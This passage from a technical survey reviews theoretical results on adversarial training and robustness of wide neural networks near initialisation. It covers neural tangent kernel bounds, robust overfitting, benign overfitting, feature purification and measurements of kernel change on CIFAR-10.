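Unlike earlier theorems, which set only a minimum width, this one also sets a maximum of order nε²/(ρR²), where n is the number of training examples. The network must therefore have far fewer neurons than training examples. Without an attacker (ρ = 0), this maximum disappears.

The true radius can be much larger than 10. If it is 10⁵⁵, as in the earlier ten-dimensional example, the width would be about 10⁴⁴⁸ and the number of training examples about 10⁵⁵⁸. The result is best read as describing what is possible in the limit.

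Corollary 4.3 shows that with s = n^(−1/6), η = n^(1/6), t = n and m = √n, the robust test loss converges to the lowest possible value as n grows. Convergence is slow because the linearisation error shrinks like n^(−1/36) with these choices, so halving it takes about 70 billion times as much data. For fixed R, Corollary 4.2 implies a better rate of about n^(−1/10) at a width of about n^(4/5).

### What the proof idealises

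Training uses an exact attack on every example at every step. Li and Telgarsky leave open whether training with a weaker attack such as PGD could guarantee robustness against optimal attacks, or at least against PGD itself. The earlier inequality L_rob ≤ L_A + κ suggests a partial answer. If the attack comes within κ of the worst training loss at the returned weights, the regret argument should still work, and the final bound should increase by only κ. But there is no proof that κ is small for PGD.

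The stopping rule requires knowing R, which depends on the unknown distribution. Li and Telgarsky suggest choosing the stopping point with a validation set instead. In the limit of Corollary 4.3, one could also let the stopping radius grow more slowly than n^(1/48), so that it eventually exceeds any fixed R while the error terms still go to zero. Li and Telgarsky need early stopping to stay near initialisation, and they expect to stop well before the phase in which prolonged training worsens robustness.

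A network can have a robust logistic loss close to the best possible and still have a high robust error. Take two inputs, −1 and +1, each equally likely to have either label, and an attacker who can move either one to the other. A constant output of zero has the lowest loss, ln 2, and classifying everything as +1 gives a robust error of 50%. A network that outputs 0.001 at +1 and −0.001 at −1 has almost the same loss, but its robust error is 100% because the attacker can always choose the input where the output has the wrong sign.

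Moving the decision threshold from 0 to 0.01 fixes the problem in this example, because the network then assigns every input to one class. Theorem 3.3 shows that a suitable threshold always exists. For the logistic loss, the robust error at the best threshold exceeds the lowest possible error by at most 1.22 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows up to 12 percentage points of excess error. The best threshold depends on the true distribution, so in practice one would have to estimate the threshold from held-out data perturbed by a strong attack.

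The guarantee also covers only two classes and networks with one hidden layer.

### Why the lower bound of 0.9 does not apply

For well-separated classes, the lowest robust test loss can be zero. The trained network then has a robust error of order ε at the ordinary threshold, since each example misclassified under attack has a loss of at least ln 2. For the same distribution, Wang and colleagues prove that every network within a constant radius of a standard initialisation has a robust error of at least 0.9.

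The factor s does not change the sign of the network's output, so the untrained network of Li and Telgarsky is just as easy to attack as a standard one. But a small s, like the small output weights of Zhang and colleagues, means that moving the weights within a radius R of initialisation is enough to replace the random starting function.

Measured in the unit Wang and colleagues use, this movement is much larger. Removing the factor s gives a standard network with the same signs, in which each neuron has moved by up to R/(s√m), so the constant C₀ would have to be R/s. The bound 6sd on the starting output forces s below about ε/(6d), so R/s is at least of order Rd/ε. The largest starting output over all inputs is of order √d, and even if s only had to bring that below ε, R/s would be of order R√d/ε. The negative theorem's lower bound on the input gradient already becomes vacuous when C₀ is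 near √(d/2).

The negative and positive theorems can both hold because the negative one keeps C₀ fixed as the dimension grows, while the positive one fixes the dimension and lets R/s grow as ε shrinks.

### Perturbations of constant size

Li and Telgarsky remark that the analysis of Gao and colleagues cannot handle constant-sized perturbations as the width increases. This does not match the existence theorem or the two convergence theorems, because the perturbation sets in all three stay the same at every width.

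The remark may come from a lemma in the proof for deep networks. Lemma A.5 bounds how much the weight gradient changes when an input moves by up to δ, and it requires

R/√m + δ ≤ c/(H⁶ (ln m)³)

for a small constant c and depth H. If δ were the size of the attack, the allowed attack would indeed shrink with width. But δ is only the spacing of the net of inputs in that proof, which the next lemma sets to R/√m. Because the net covers the whole sphere, an attacker may move any distance.

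The real differences are that Li and Telgarsky allow overlapping classes and bound the loss on new data.

### When more width makes test robustness worse

The maximum width in Corollary 4.2 might be an artefact of the grid argument. The best evidence that width can do real harm comes from *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022), which calculates the robust test error exactly in a simpler model.

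The data follow a linear rule, y = β·x + noise, with standard Gaussian inputs and a vector β of length 1. The model has m neurons, each with a fixed random hidden weight vector of length 1 and a ReLU shifted to have mean zero. Adversarial training adjusts only the output weights and finds the exact minimum of the squared loss under worst-case perturbations of size ρ. The width m, the number of examples n and the dimension d all go to infinity in fixed proportions. Inputs have length about √d, so a perturbation of size ρ = 1 is small relative to the input, but it can change the true rule's output by 1.

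The calculation is possible because a perturbation of fixed size switches few neurons in high dimension. The worst error at a training point is then approximately

|y − f(x)| + ρ‖∇f(x)‖,

and the gradient has nearly the same length at almost all training points. Adversarial training therefore behaves like ordinary regression with a penalty on one overall slope. The limiting robust error follows from an optimisation over a handful of numbers, and simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 match it closely.

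Without an attacker, the test error peaks at m = n and is lowest at infinite width. With an attacker, the best width can be finite. For three examples per dimension, noiseless labels and ρ up to 0.5, the best width is larger than n, and the robust error rises beyond it. With much more data per dimension and ρ = 0.1, the best width can be smaller than n. In one setting with 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the robust error rises with width over the whole range.

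In the settings with three examples per dimension, when ρ is 1 or more, the trained model does worse on new data than always predicting zero, at every width. It does at least as well on the training set, because predicting zero is one of the options available to training.

Li and Telgarsky cite this work as a sign that some dependence on width may be unavoidable. In both results, extra width is harmless without an attacker and can hurt with one. The models are also similar, since a linearised network is a linear combination of fixed random features. But Hassani and Javanmard minimise the training loss completely, with no limit on the weights, and keep the ratio of width to data fixed. Early stopping limits the weights, and Corollary 4.2 keeps the width far below n. The exact calculation therefore does not show that width would hurt an early-stopped network near initialisation.

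For a fixed dimension, the gap between training and test loss can probably be bounded without a maximum width, by an argument that neither paper gives. Within radius R of initialisation, the output of a very wide linearised ReLU network changes by at most order R√h when the input moves a short distance h. Functions with this property form a class whose complexity depends on R and d but not on width, and taking the worst case over perturbation sets does not increase that complexity. The gap should then shrink at least as fast as roughly R·n^(−1/(2d)). This rate is too slow to be useful in high dimension, since even at d = 10, halving this bound takes about a million times as much data. When the dimension grows in proportion to n, as in the model of Hassani and Javanmard, the argument gives no guarantee.

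## Which nearby network training ends at

Many wide networks near initialisation fit the training data exactly, and training may end at a fragile one even when a robust one is nearby.

If the starting output is zero and the network is wide enough to stay lazy, ordinary training with the squared loss ends at the exact fit with the smallest total Euclidean weight change. This is because every gradient step moves the weights along a combination of the n output gradients at the training inputs, and no other exact fit can be reached this way. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network computes the minimum-norm interpolant, the function with the smallest RKHS norm among those that match every label. Any robust network that also matches every label is at least as far from the starting weights.

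A small calculation, which none of the papers gives, shows how fragile the nearest fit can be. Take n perpendicular inputs of length 1 with labels ±1. The kernel of the two-layer ReLU network is 1/2 for identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular ones, so the minimum-norm interpolant is

f(x) = 2 Σ_i y_i K(x_i, x).

Near a right angle, the kernel changes at a rate of 1/4 with the inner product. If an attacker moves x₁ by −y₁η Σ_i y_i x_i, each of the other n − 1 terms shifts the output by about η/2 towards the wrong sign. The output at x₁ has size 1, so η ≈ 2/n is enough to change its sign, and the step has length η√n = 2/√n. For n = d = 784 this is 0.07. The inputs are 1.41 apart, so for any ρ below 0.7, the sum-of-caps theorem of Zhang and colleagues guarantees a robust network within some finite radius of initialisation. Both networks are close to initialisation if the width is large enough,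 but ordinary training ends at the one that misclassifies x₁ after a step of 0.07.

### The functions of the ReLU kernel

When labels are noisy, it matters when training stops. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* analyses ordinary training on unaltered inputs with such labels. The inputs are random points in the unit cube, and each label is the value of an unknown function f* plus noise. The ReLU networks start from a mirrored initialisation, and gradient flow trains all layers on the squared loss. The dimension d stays fixed as n grows. At every training time, a wide enough network's prediction stays within order m^(−1/12) of its limiting kernel's prediction, up to a logarithmic factor, so the whole analysis takes place near initialisation.

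The paper measures robustness by the adversarial risk

R_A = E[ max { (f̂(x′) − f*(x))² : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ } ],

where f̂ is the trained function and the average is over the training data and a fresh input x.

To bound this risk, the paper first identifies the kernel's function space. A function has Sobolev smoothness s if its derivatives up to order s have a finite average square. For fractional s, a condition on how fast the function's high-frequency components die away takes the place of derivatives. The RKHS of the ReLU tangent kernel on the unit cube consists of exactly the functions with smoothness

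s = (d + 1)/2.

For d = 1, that means one derivative, so the space contains functions with kinks but none with jumps. In d dimensions, a function needs more than d/2 derivatives in this sense to be guaranteed continuous. The kernel's functions have only half a derivative more than d/2, so narrow spikes can have fairly small norms. A spike of height 1 and width w has a squared norm of order 1/w in every dimension.

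The spacing of the training points gives a rough estimate of the radius R, which is how far the weights move to fit noise. With n training points in d dimensions, neighbours are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. Placing a spike of that width at each point, with height equal to the noise level σ, gives a total squared norm of about σ²·n^(1 + 1/d), so R is of order σ·n^(1/2 + 1/(2d)). R grows with the number of training points but not with the width of the network, so a wide enough network can fit all the noise and still be lazy.

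### Stopping before the noise

If f* has smoothness s > d/2, the paper proves that stopping at time t* = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) gives

R_A ≤ C·( n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + ρ^(2 min(1,s)) ).

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for the worst function of that smoothness. The first term is the usual statistical error without an attacker. The second is unavoidable because even a perfect copy of f* changes when the input moves by ρ.

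If f* belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the first term is n^(−2/3) for d = 1 and close to n^(−1/2) for large d. The rate stays this fast in high dimension only because functions in that space must have about d/2 derivatives. The constant C also depends on d.

The proof splits the risk into the ordinary error of f̂ and how much f̂ varies within distance ρ. The variation is at most of order ρ^(min(1,s)) times the Sobolev norm of f̂, and early stopping keeps this norm bounded as n grows. Early stopping here prevents the network from fitting the noise, whereas Li and Telgarsky use it to keep the weights near initialisation, which in this setting happens without it.

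The stopping time t* does not depend on ρ, so the time that is best for unaltered inputs also gives the best possible rate under attack, and adversarial training could improve only the constant. This result is specific to regression with a smooth target. Early stopping would not help with the perpendicular inputs above, where there is no noise to avoid.

### Fitting the noise exactly

If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the guarantee fails. For Gaussian noise and a bounded f*, the paper proves that the minimum-norm interpolant satisfies

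R_A ≥ D·log(nρ^d)

for some constant D > 0, provided that nρ^d goes to infinity and n is large enough.

A ball of radius ρ contains on the order of nρ^d training points. An exact fit passes through all their noisy labels, so an attacker can choose the point in the ball where the noise was most extreme. The noise typically spans about 5 standard deviations across 100 points and nearly 8 across 10,000, and the squared span grows like the logarithm of the number of points.

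This argument does not use the kernel or the minimum norm, so it applies to every function that fits the labels exactly, including networks far from initialisation and adversarially trained networks. The risk also grows slowly, since doubling the logarithm requires squaring the number of points per ball.

The condition on nρ^d limits this theorem to low dimensions. At ρ = 0.05 and d = 784, nρ^d exceeds 1 only when n is above 10¹⁰²⁰. The condition also requires many training points to lie inside each perturbation ball, whereas the existence theorems assume that balls around points with different labels do not touch.

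The same lower bound holds at every finite training time beyond n^(1 + 6/d). To show this, the paper proves that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is proportional to the distance between the two closest training points. That eigenvalue determines how long training takes to fit the last of the noise. For n = 400 and d = 5, the lower bound holds beyond a time of about 530,000, while the optimal stopping time is about 26 for a target in the kernel's space. The theorems do not cover the times in between.

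Low average error does not protect against this. In 2023, Haas and colleagues designed a kernel that adds a very narrow peak of width n^(−3/d) to the tangent kernel. Its interpolant follows f* almost everywhere but has a thin spike at each training point. The spikes occupy a vanishing share of the cube, so the average error goes to zero even though the function fits all the noise. An attacker can still move an input onto a spike, and *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* proves that the adversarial risk again grows at least like log(nρ^d).

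### The U-shaped curve

The paper's experiments follow the exact kernel dynamics on three data sets, with ρ equal to 0, 0.02 and 0.05. The first has one-dimensional inputs, the target sin(2πx) and noise of standard deviation 0.3. The second has five-dimensional inputs, a similar sine target and the same noise. The third uses ten measurements, such as age and blood pressure, to predict the progression of diabetes. In all three, the adversarial risk falls and then rises with training time. The rise is steep in one dimension, while in the other two the risk levels off at a poor value.

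The one-dimensional curve fits the theory well, but the five-dimensional curve is weaker evidence for the lower bound, although the paper presents it as confirmation. At ρ = 0.05, a five-dimensional ball has a volume of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so even with 400 training points, fewer than one ball in a thousand contains any of them. The curves for ρ = 0 are also U-shaped, which suggests that most of the rise in five dimensions is ordinary overfitting.

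The adversarial loss was also U-shaped when the researchers trained a real ReLU network, with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, on ten noisy one-dimensional points. At the best stopping time, the network's output was a smooth curve close to f*. By the end of training, it had sharp peaks at the noisy points.

They also tried to repair the overfitted predictor by combining its outputs at randomly perturbed inputs and discarding the extreme values. This kept the risk stable in one dimension, even at training times near 10⁶, but performed poorly on the other two data sets.

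### Long adversarial training

Adversarial training can also go on too long. In practice, robust accuracy on new data often peaks early and then declines while the adversarial training loss keeps falling, which researchers call robust overfitting. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023; journal version 2025) offers an explanation for very wide networks of any depth.

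They replace the perturbation set with a search of fixed duration S. The search starts at x_i and follows the gradient that raises the loss, with a learning rate η_i(t) that controls the strength of the attack. In the linearised description, they also hold the network's input gradient at x_i at its starting value. For the squared loss and a single output, the attack then multiplies the error at each training point by a factor:

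f(x̃_i) − y_i = e^(κ_i η_i S) · (f(x_i) − y_i),

where x̃_i is the attacked input and κ_i is the squared length of the starting input gradient. Solving the training equations with these enlarged errors gives

f_t(x) = f₀(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−KΞ(t))) (f₀(X) − y).

Here X stands for the list of training inputs, K is the kernel matrix between them, and Ξ(t) is a diagonal matrix with entries

Ξ_i(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(κ_i η_i(τ) S) dτ.

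In ordinary training every Ξ_i(t) equals t. Adversarial training in effect gives each training point its own training time, which passes faster than t. This changes the path that training takes, but as t grows every Ξ_i(t) goes to infinity, the exponential term vanishes, and the network converges to the same exact fit that ordinary training would reach. Fu and Wang call this degeneration. They add that it may not occur for large perturbations, because the Ξ_i(t) can then grow at such different rates that the exponential term does not vanish.

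This conclusion follows largely from the simplifications. The search moves at a speed proportional to the error at x_i, so it stops once the network fits x_i. A stronger attack would keep searching the rest of the perturbation set, where a network that fits x_i exactly may still be badly wrong. The linearised equations also evaluate the weight gradients at x_i instead of x̃_i, so the learned function is always a combination of the same n kernel functions as in ordinary training, and only one such combination fits all the labels.

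Fu and Wang prove that the real network follows this description in a limit where the input dimension and the widths both go to infinity. In that limit the inputs have length about √d, so a perturbation of order 1 hardly changes the weight gradients. At fixed dimension, with an exact attack and well-separated data, the regret bounds guarantee a low attacked loss on average over the steps they cover, which rules out settling early at a fragile fit. With a mirrored initialisation, every κ_i is zero and the description predicts no difference between adversarial and ordinary training.

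The experiments are more informative about which functions lie nearby. Fu and Wang's method, Adv-NTK, sets the clock readings directly instead of letting the clocks run. It builds the infinite-width network from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and chooses the readings that minimise the loss on another 2,000 under PGD attack. The table gives robust test accuracy in per cent for attacks that change each pixel value by at most ρ.

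| Network and attack | Finite width, after adversarial training | Infinite width, exact fit | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fully connected layers, ρ = 4/255 | 28.7 | 16.2 | 29.0 |
| 5 fully connected layers, ρ = 8/255 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| 5 convolutional layers, ρ = 4/255 | 20.1 | 8.0 | 30.5 |
| 5 convolutional layers, ρ = 8/255 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 23.5 |

The functions in the last two columns belong to the same kernel's space, so wide networks near initialisation can compute both. The exact fit is much less robust than the other function, but even the more robust one fails on about 70% or more of the images. The finite networks usually reached their highest robust accuracy early in training, and at that point they did better than Adv-NTK. Fu and Wang suspect that the non-linearity of finite networks explains the difference.

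### Training that leaves the neighbourhood

With the logistic or exponential loss, the loss approaches zero only as the network's outputs grow infinitely large, so endless training takes the weights arbitrarily far from initialisation. Once gradient flow classifies every training point correctly, the direction of the weight vector converges to that of a stationary point, called a KKT point, of a constrained optimisation problem. The problem is to minimise the weight vector's distance from the origin, rather than from its random initialisation, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

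Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that gradient training can select fragile networks when robust ones exist. With inputs scaled to length 1, their robust network has one neuron per training point, with a bias that keeps the neuron off at all the others. If no two inputs have an inner product above 1/2 in absolute value, changing this network's prediction at any training point takes a perturbation longer than 1/8. Yet at every KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem for two-layer ReLU networks, a perturbation of order 1/√n is enough to flip the prediction at each of the n training points, provided that neither class is too small. The perturbation is a multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i, subtracted from inputs labelled +1 and added to those labelled −1.

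This is the same direction as in the kernel example, and the attack works for a similar reason. Each training input contributes a small slope along its own direction, so a step along the sum of these directions uses all n slopes at once. In the robust network, by contrast, only one neuron is active near each training point.

The theorem holds for any width and any initialisation, but the inputs must be nearly perpendicular. If u is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, the number of training points n can be at most about 1/(3u), and never more than (d + 1)/3, where d is the input dimension. For random inputs with d = 784, the limit is about five points. An extension replaces n with the number of training points that attain the margin exactly. In experiments with many more training points than dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation still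 flipped almost all the labels, and that the size of the perturbation did not depend on the width.

Even when the limit is the most robust network possible, training may take very long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with two ReLU neurons,

f(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂),

and two training points, −1 and +1, labelled by their signs. The best decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient flow with the exponential loss converges to it. For gradient descent with a fixed step size η, they prove that the distance from this optimum shrinks only like 1/ln t, for almost every start that already classifies both points correctly.

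The slowness comes from an imbalance in the starting weights. After a while each neuron responds to only one of the points, and the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initialisation and is almost never zero. Training can reduce its effect only by increasing the denominator, which grows like ln t. In 10,000 simulated runs, 2,368 learned to classify both points, and theory predicts a numerator with absolute value above 1 for about 10% of these. With a numerator of 1 and η = 0.05, getting within 0.1 of the optimum would take around 10⁵ steps, but getting within 0.01 would take more than 10⁴⁰, so nearly all the steps are needed for the last few per cent of the margin.

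Neither result describes networks near initialisation, and both concern training without an attacker.

### When fitting noisy labels does little harm

Adversarial training can fit wrong labels and still generalise robustly if the dimension is very high. In Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, each input is x = ±μ + ξ, where μ is a fixed signal, its sign is the true class, and ξ is noise with independent coordinates. A small fraction β of the labels is wrong. The main conditions are

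d ≥ C·max{ ‖μ‖²n, n²(ln(n/δ) + ρ²) } and ρ ≤ ‖μ‖,

where δ is the allowed failure probability and C a constant.

Under these and some milder conditions, adversarial training of a two-layer network reaches zero robust training error, wrong labels included. The robust test error is at most

β + 2·exp( −cλ‖μ‖² ( ‖μ‖√(n/d)/C − ρ/‖μ‖ )² ),

as long as the inner bracket is not negative. Here c is a constant and λ depends on the noise distribution. No classifier can have a robust error below β when labels flip independently, so this is close to optimal when the exponential term is small.

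In such high dimensions, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and much longer than μ. The network can fit a wrong label through that input's own noise direction, which hardly affects its output on a new input. The logarithmic lower bound for interpolants doesn't apply here because it requires many training points inside every perturbation ball, and these training points are about √d apart, much farther than the radius of the balls.

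The conditions are hard to meet, since with 50,000 training points d would have to exceed 2.5 billion even if C = 1. The allowed perturbations are also small, because the first condition keeps ‖μ‖, and therefore ρ, below √(d/n). Inputs have length about √d, so this bound is about 1/√n of the input length, the same order as the attack of Vardi and colleagues. The proof relies on adversarial training with such small perturbations following nearly the same path as ordinary training.

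The training is deliberately not lazy, because the initial weights are so small that the first gradient step dominates them, and the weights may then grow without limit. In experiments with 100 training points, 1,000 neurons and β = 0.1, the robust training loss went to zero while the robust test error approached 0.1. The test error was higher for weaker signals, higher dimensions and stronger attacks. Some of these runs used only 500 to 1,500 dimensions, well below the n² = 10,000 that the theorem would require with C = 1, so the effect may extend beyond the theorem's conditions.

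## Whether robustness requires the network to learn new features

A robust network near random initialisation can explain the robustness of real networks only if training stays close to initialisation. One way to check is to recompute the neural tangent kernel from the current weights during training, which gives what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the empirical kernel. This kernel is computed from the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. These gradients act as features of the input, one per weight. In the lazy regime they keep their random starting values, and training only changes how the network combines them. If the kernel changes by more than a rescaling, the network has learned new features.

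### A data model with hidden sparse structure

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that robustness can depend on learned features. In their sparse-coding model, each input combines a few entries of a fixed dictionary:

x = Mz + ξ.

The columns M_1, …, M_d of M are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and ξ is noise. The hidden vector z has d independent coordinates, of which only about k are non-zero. Each non-zero coordinate has an absolute value between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of Σ_j w*_j z_j, where every w*_j has an absolute value of order 1.

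Suppose d = 10,000, k = d^0.36 ≈ 28, every w*_j is ±1 and there is no noise. The linear function Σ_j w*_j (M_j·x) then classifies every unaltered input correctly, with an output of order 1. But an attacker can change all 10,000 terms slightly in the harmful direction. If this perturbation has Euclidean length ρ, it changes the output by ρ√d = 100ρ. A length of about 0.01 is therefore enough to flip the label, although the input has length about 1.

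A threshold removes most of this weakness. If the classifier ignores every term M_j·x smaller than 1/(2√k) ≈ 0.095, an attacker with ρ = 0.09 cannot push any inactive term above the threshold. Only the 28 or so active terms can then affect the output, which changes by at most 0.09 × √28 ≈ 0.5. In general, the thresholded classifier withstands perturbations much shorter than 1/√k, compared with 1/√d for the linear one. A ReLU network can implement the thresholded classifier with neurons whose weights point along the dictionary entries and whose biases set the threshold.

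### What ordinary and adversarial training do to the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li train a two-layer network of the form

f(x) = Σ_i [σ(w_i·x − b_i) − σ(−w_i·x − b_i)],

with slightly more than d neurons, tiny random starting weights and a small amount of noise inside each neuron. They raise the biases on a fixed schedule. By chance, some neurons start slightly better aligned with one dictionary entry than with the others. Training amplifies this advantage until such a neuron points mostly along that entry. The final weights have almost no correlation with the starting weights, so this training is far from lazy.

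The neurons also pick up a small contribution from every other entry. After ordinary training, a typical neuron that has specialised in entry j looks, up to scale and constants, like

w_i ≈ w*_j M_j + (k/d) Σ_{l≠j} w*_l M_l.

Allen-Zhu and Li call this sum a dense mixture. It accumulates because y·Σ_l w*_l z_l is never negative, so moving a neuron along Σ_l w*_l M_l reduces the loss on average. On an unaltered input, the mixture adds a negligible amount to a neuron's input, only about k/d ≈ 0.003, so removing it would not noticeably reduce the ordinary training loss.

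An attacker who moves x by ρ against the mixture shifts each neuron's input by about kρ/√d. About k features are active, so the output changes by roughly k²ρ/√d. In the example, ρ ≈ 0.13 changes the output by 1. This rough estimate agrees with the theorem that ordinary training reaches almost perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs but almost zero robust accuracy at a perturbation size slightly below 1/√k. Neither more data nor longer training helps. The harmful direction depends on the data and not on the random initialisation, so the same perturbation also works against independently trained networks.

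For k = d^0.36, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training starting from these weights brings the robust error on new data close to zero for perturbations up to 1/k^(0.5+c), where c is a small constant. The training changes the weights by only a small fraction of their length, mostly by shrinking the dense mixtures, which is the "purification" in the paper's title.

The guarantee covers every perturbation within the limit, although training uses only the fast gradient method, an attack that takes a single gradient step. Near the trained weights, the output is almost linear in the perturbation for most inputs, so one step comes close to the worst case. For this data model, the proof therefore shows that training against the single-step attack also makes the network robust to the strongest possible attack within the limit. The convergence theorems for lazy networks do not establish this.

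The proof also uses a regret argument like the one for lazy networks, but the training path starts at the weights that ordinary training has learned. The reference weights differ from these by about the size of the dense mixtures. Here the robust network is close to a trained network and far from a random one.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-34, two standard image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the cosine between a neuron's weights before and after training should be below about 0.2, and that between its weights after ordinary training and after subsequent adversarial training should be above about 0.8. Their measurements support this pattern, but the test somewhat favoured it, because in the layer-by-layer experiments on ResNet-34 they stopped the last stage of training as soon as accuracy matched that of an earlier adversarially trained network.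 They did so because neurons might otherwise drift or exchange roles.

Starting from learned weights made little difference to robust accuracy. With a limit of 4/255 on the change to each pixel value, ResNet-34 reached 61.4% from random weights and 61.9% from ordinarily trained ones. Ordinary training alone gave 0.0%.

### The lower bound for the tangent kernel

Allen-Zhu and Li also state that the tangent kernel of their network cannot be robust on this data. The bound covers all functions of the form

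p(x) = Σ_i (v_i·x) · E[ 1(w_i·x + g_i ≥ b_i) − 1(−w_i·x + g_i ≥ b_i) ],

where the w_i are random Gaussian starting weights, the average is over the noise g_i inside each neuron, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training may choose any vectors v_i, however large. The bound therefore has no radius R, and p contains no random starting function. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, need both a small radius and a standard random start to prove that lazy networks are vulnerable.

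The precise statement, Theorem G.1, assumes that the dictionary is the identity matrix, the inputs have no noise, the width is at most d^C for a constant C > 1, and the biases and internal noise grow more slowly than any power of d. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ρ = d^(−c), where the constant c > 0 depends on C. If d is large enough and k lies between d^(c/100) and d^(0.5−c/100), then with high probability over the w_i, every such p has a robust error of at least about 1/2 on the data distribution.

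The proof smooths p with random noise and expands it as a polynomial. It then finds a perturbation δ, spread over many coordinates, at which the polynomial is large. A typical input z has few non-zero coordinates, so adding z or −z to δ barely changes the polynomial's value, and p has the same sign at z + δ and −z + δ. But z and −z have opposite labels, so p must misclassify one of the two perturbed inputs. Unlike the threshold in the robust classifier, the random features cannot filter out many small changes.

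However, the minus sign inside p appears to be a mistake. The gradient of the network has a plus sign there, as in the paper's own gradient formula. With the minus sign, p(−x) = p(x) for every x. Since x and −x are equally likely and have opposite labels, p misclassifies half of all inputs even without an attacker, so the printed theorem is trivially true. The main idea of the proof does not rely on this symmetry and may well work with the correct sign. For example, if all biases are zero, the corrected p is linear and the simple attack on linear functions applies. For other biases, the expansion would have to be redone, because the printed version relies on terms that vanish when the sign is corrected.

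The constants also make the bound far removed from practical settings. The proof requires ρ to be at least d^(−1/(100,000(C+1))). For C close to 1 and d = 784, this is about 0.99997, while no coordinate of an input exceeds 1. An attacker allowed perturbations this large can erase almost the whole input, so no classifier could be robust to it.

The intended contrast is with adversarial training of the full network, which Allen-Zhu and Li prove gives robustness to coordinate-wise changes of about 1/k^1.75. For the two results to apply at the same ρ, k can be at most about d^(1/350,000). Even k = 2 would then require d to exceed 10^100,000, so the separation applies only in the limit of very high dimension. It also covers only coordinate-wise attacks, since there is no matching lower bound for the Euclidean attacks discussed above.

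### Why the bound does not contradict the existence theorems

Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound is on the robust error on the distribution, so even a corrected version would allow a robust fit to the training data near initialisation. For example, the sum-of-caps network of Zhang and colleagues can fit every training point robustly and still have a high robust error on the distribution.

The attacks also differ. Changing every coordinate by d^(−c) moves an input a Euclidean distance of d^(0.5−c), which for small c is far more than the distance between typical inputs in this model. Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this attack because it requires that the Euclidean balls around training points do not touch.

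Gao and colleagues allow more general perturbation sets, and Li and Telgarsky prove robustness on new data. Both results fix the dimension d and allow any width needed, which may be exponential in d. The lower bound covers only widths up to a power of d, as d grows. At a fixed dimension, a network wider than d^C may still approximate the thresholded classifier with its random features.

Together, the results suggest that learned features might greatly reduce the network size needed for robustness on structured data. Allen-Zhu and Li train a network with only slightly more than d neurons.

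### How far the kernel moves in practice

Measurements from 2022 and 2023 show large changes in the kernel under adversarial training, mostly at the beginning. In 2022, Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They computed the kernel on 500 training images and compared two kernels by

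S(K₁, K₂) = 1 − Tr(K₁ᵀK₂) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This distance is zero when one kernel is a multiple of the other. Under both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel was close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two final kernels differed. When they switched from ordinary to adversarial training after 50 epochs, the kernel moved again, though much less than at the start. That fits the idea that adversarial training corrects features which ordinary training has already found.

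Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tracked the neural tangent kernel of a six-layer convolutional network during 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. Under adversarial training, with a PGD attack limited to 8/255, the kernel rotated further from its initial direction than under ordinary training, but it settled sooner and its overall size grew far less. Its 20 largest eigenvalues also made up a larger share of the kernel. In ordinary kernels, these eigenvalues tend to belong to the more robust features.

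Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with several forms of adversarial training. The network's neural tangent kernel changed very quickly at first, then hardly at all from one epoch to the next between about epochs 10 and 100. They call this second phase lazy, but the features that stay fixed during it were learned in the first phase. Small changes from one epoch to the next can also add up over 90 epochs.

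*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar early burst in ordinary training, so kernel movement is not unique to robust training. The choice of loss can also matter. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) trained a fully connected network of width 2,000 on six points with the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers. The kernel was close to its infinite-width limit at the start but diverged from it during training. Extra width alone therefore does not guarantee that a classifier stays lazy if it trains for long enough.

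### Robustness on frozen features

The kernel changes during training, but robustness may not require this change. To test this, Loo and colleagues froze the features at different stages and trained a linearised network on them for another 100 epochs. They removed the earlier network's output, so any robustness had to come from the frozen features and the new training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for PGD attacks limited to 4/255.

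| Features | Training on these features | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change | Adversarial | 81.6 | 51.8 |
| Frozen at initialisation | Ordinary | 34.1 | 0.0 |
| Frozen at initialisation | Adversarial | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| Frozen after ordinary training | Ordinary | 85.1 | 41.4 |
| Frozen after ordinary training | Adversarial | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Frozen after adversarial training | Ordinary | 79.7 | 55.5 |
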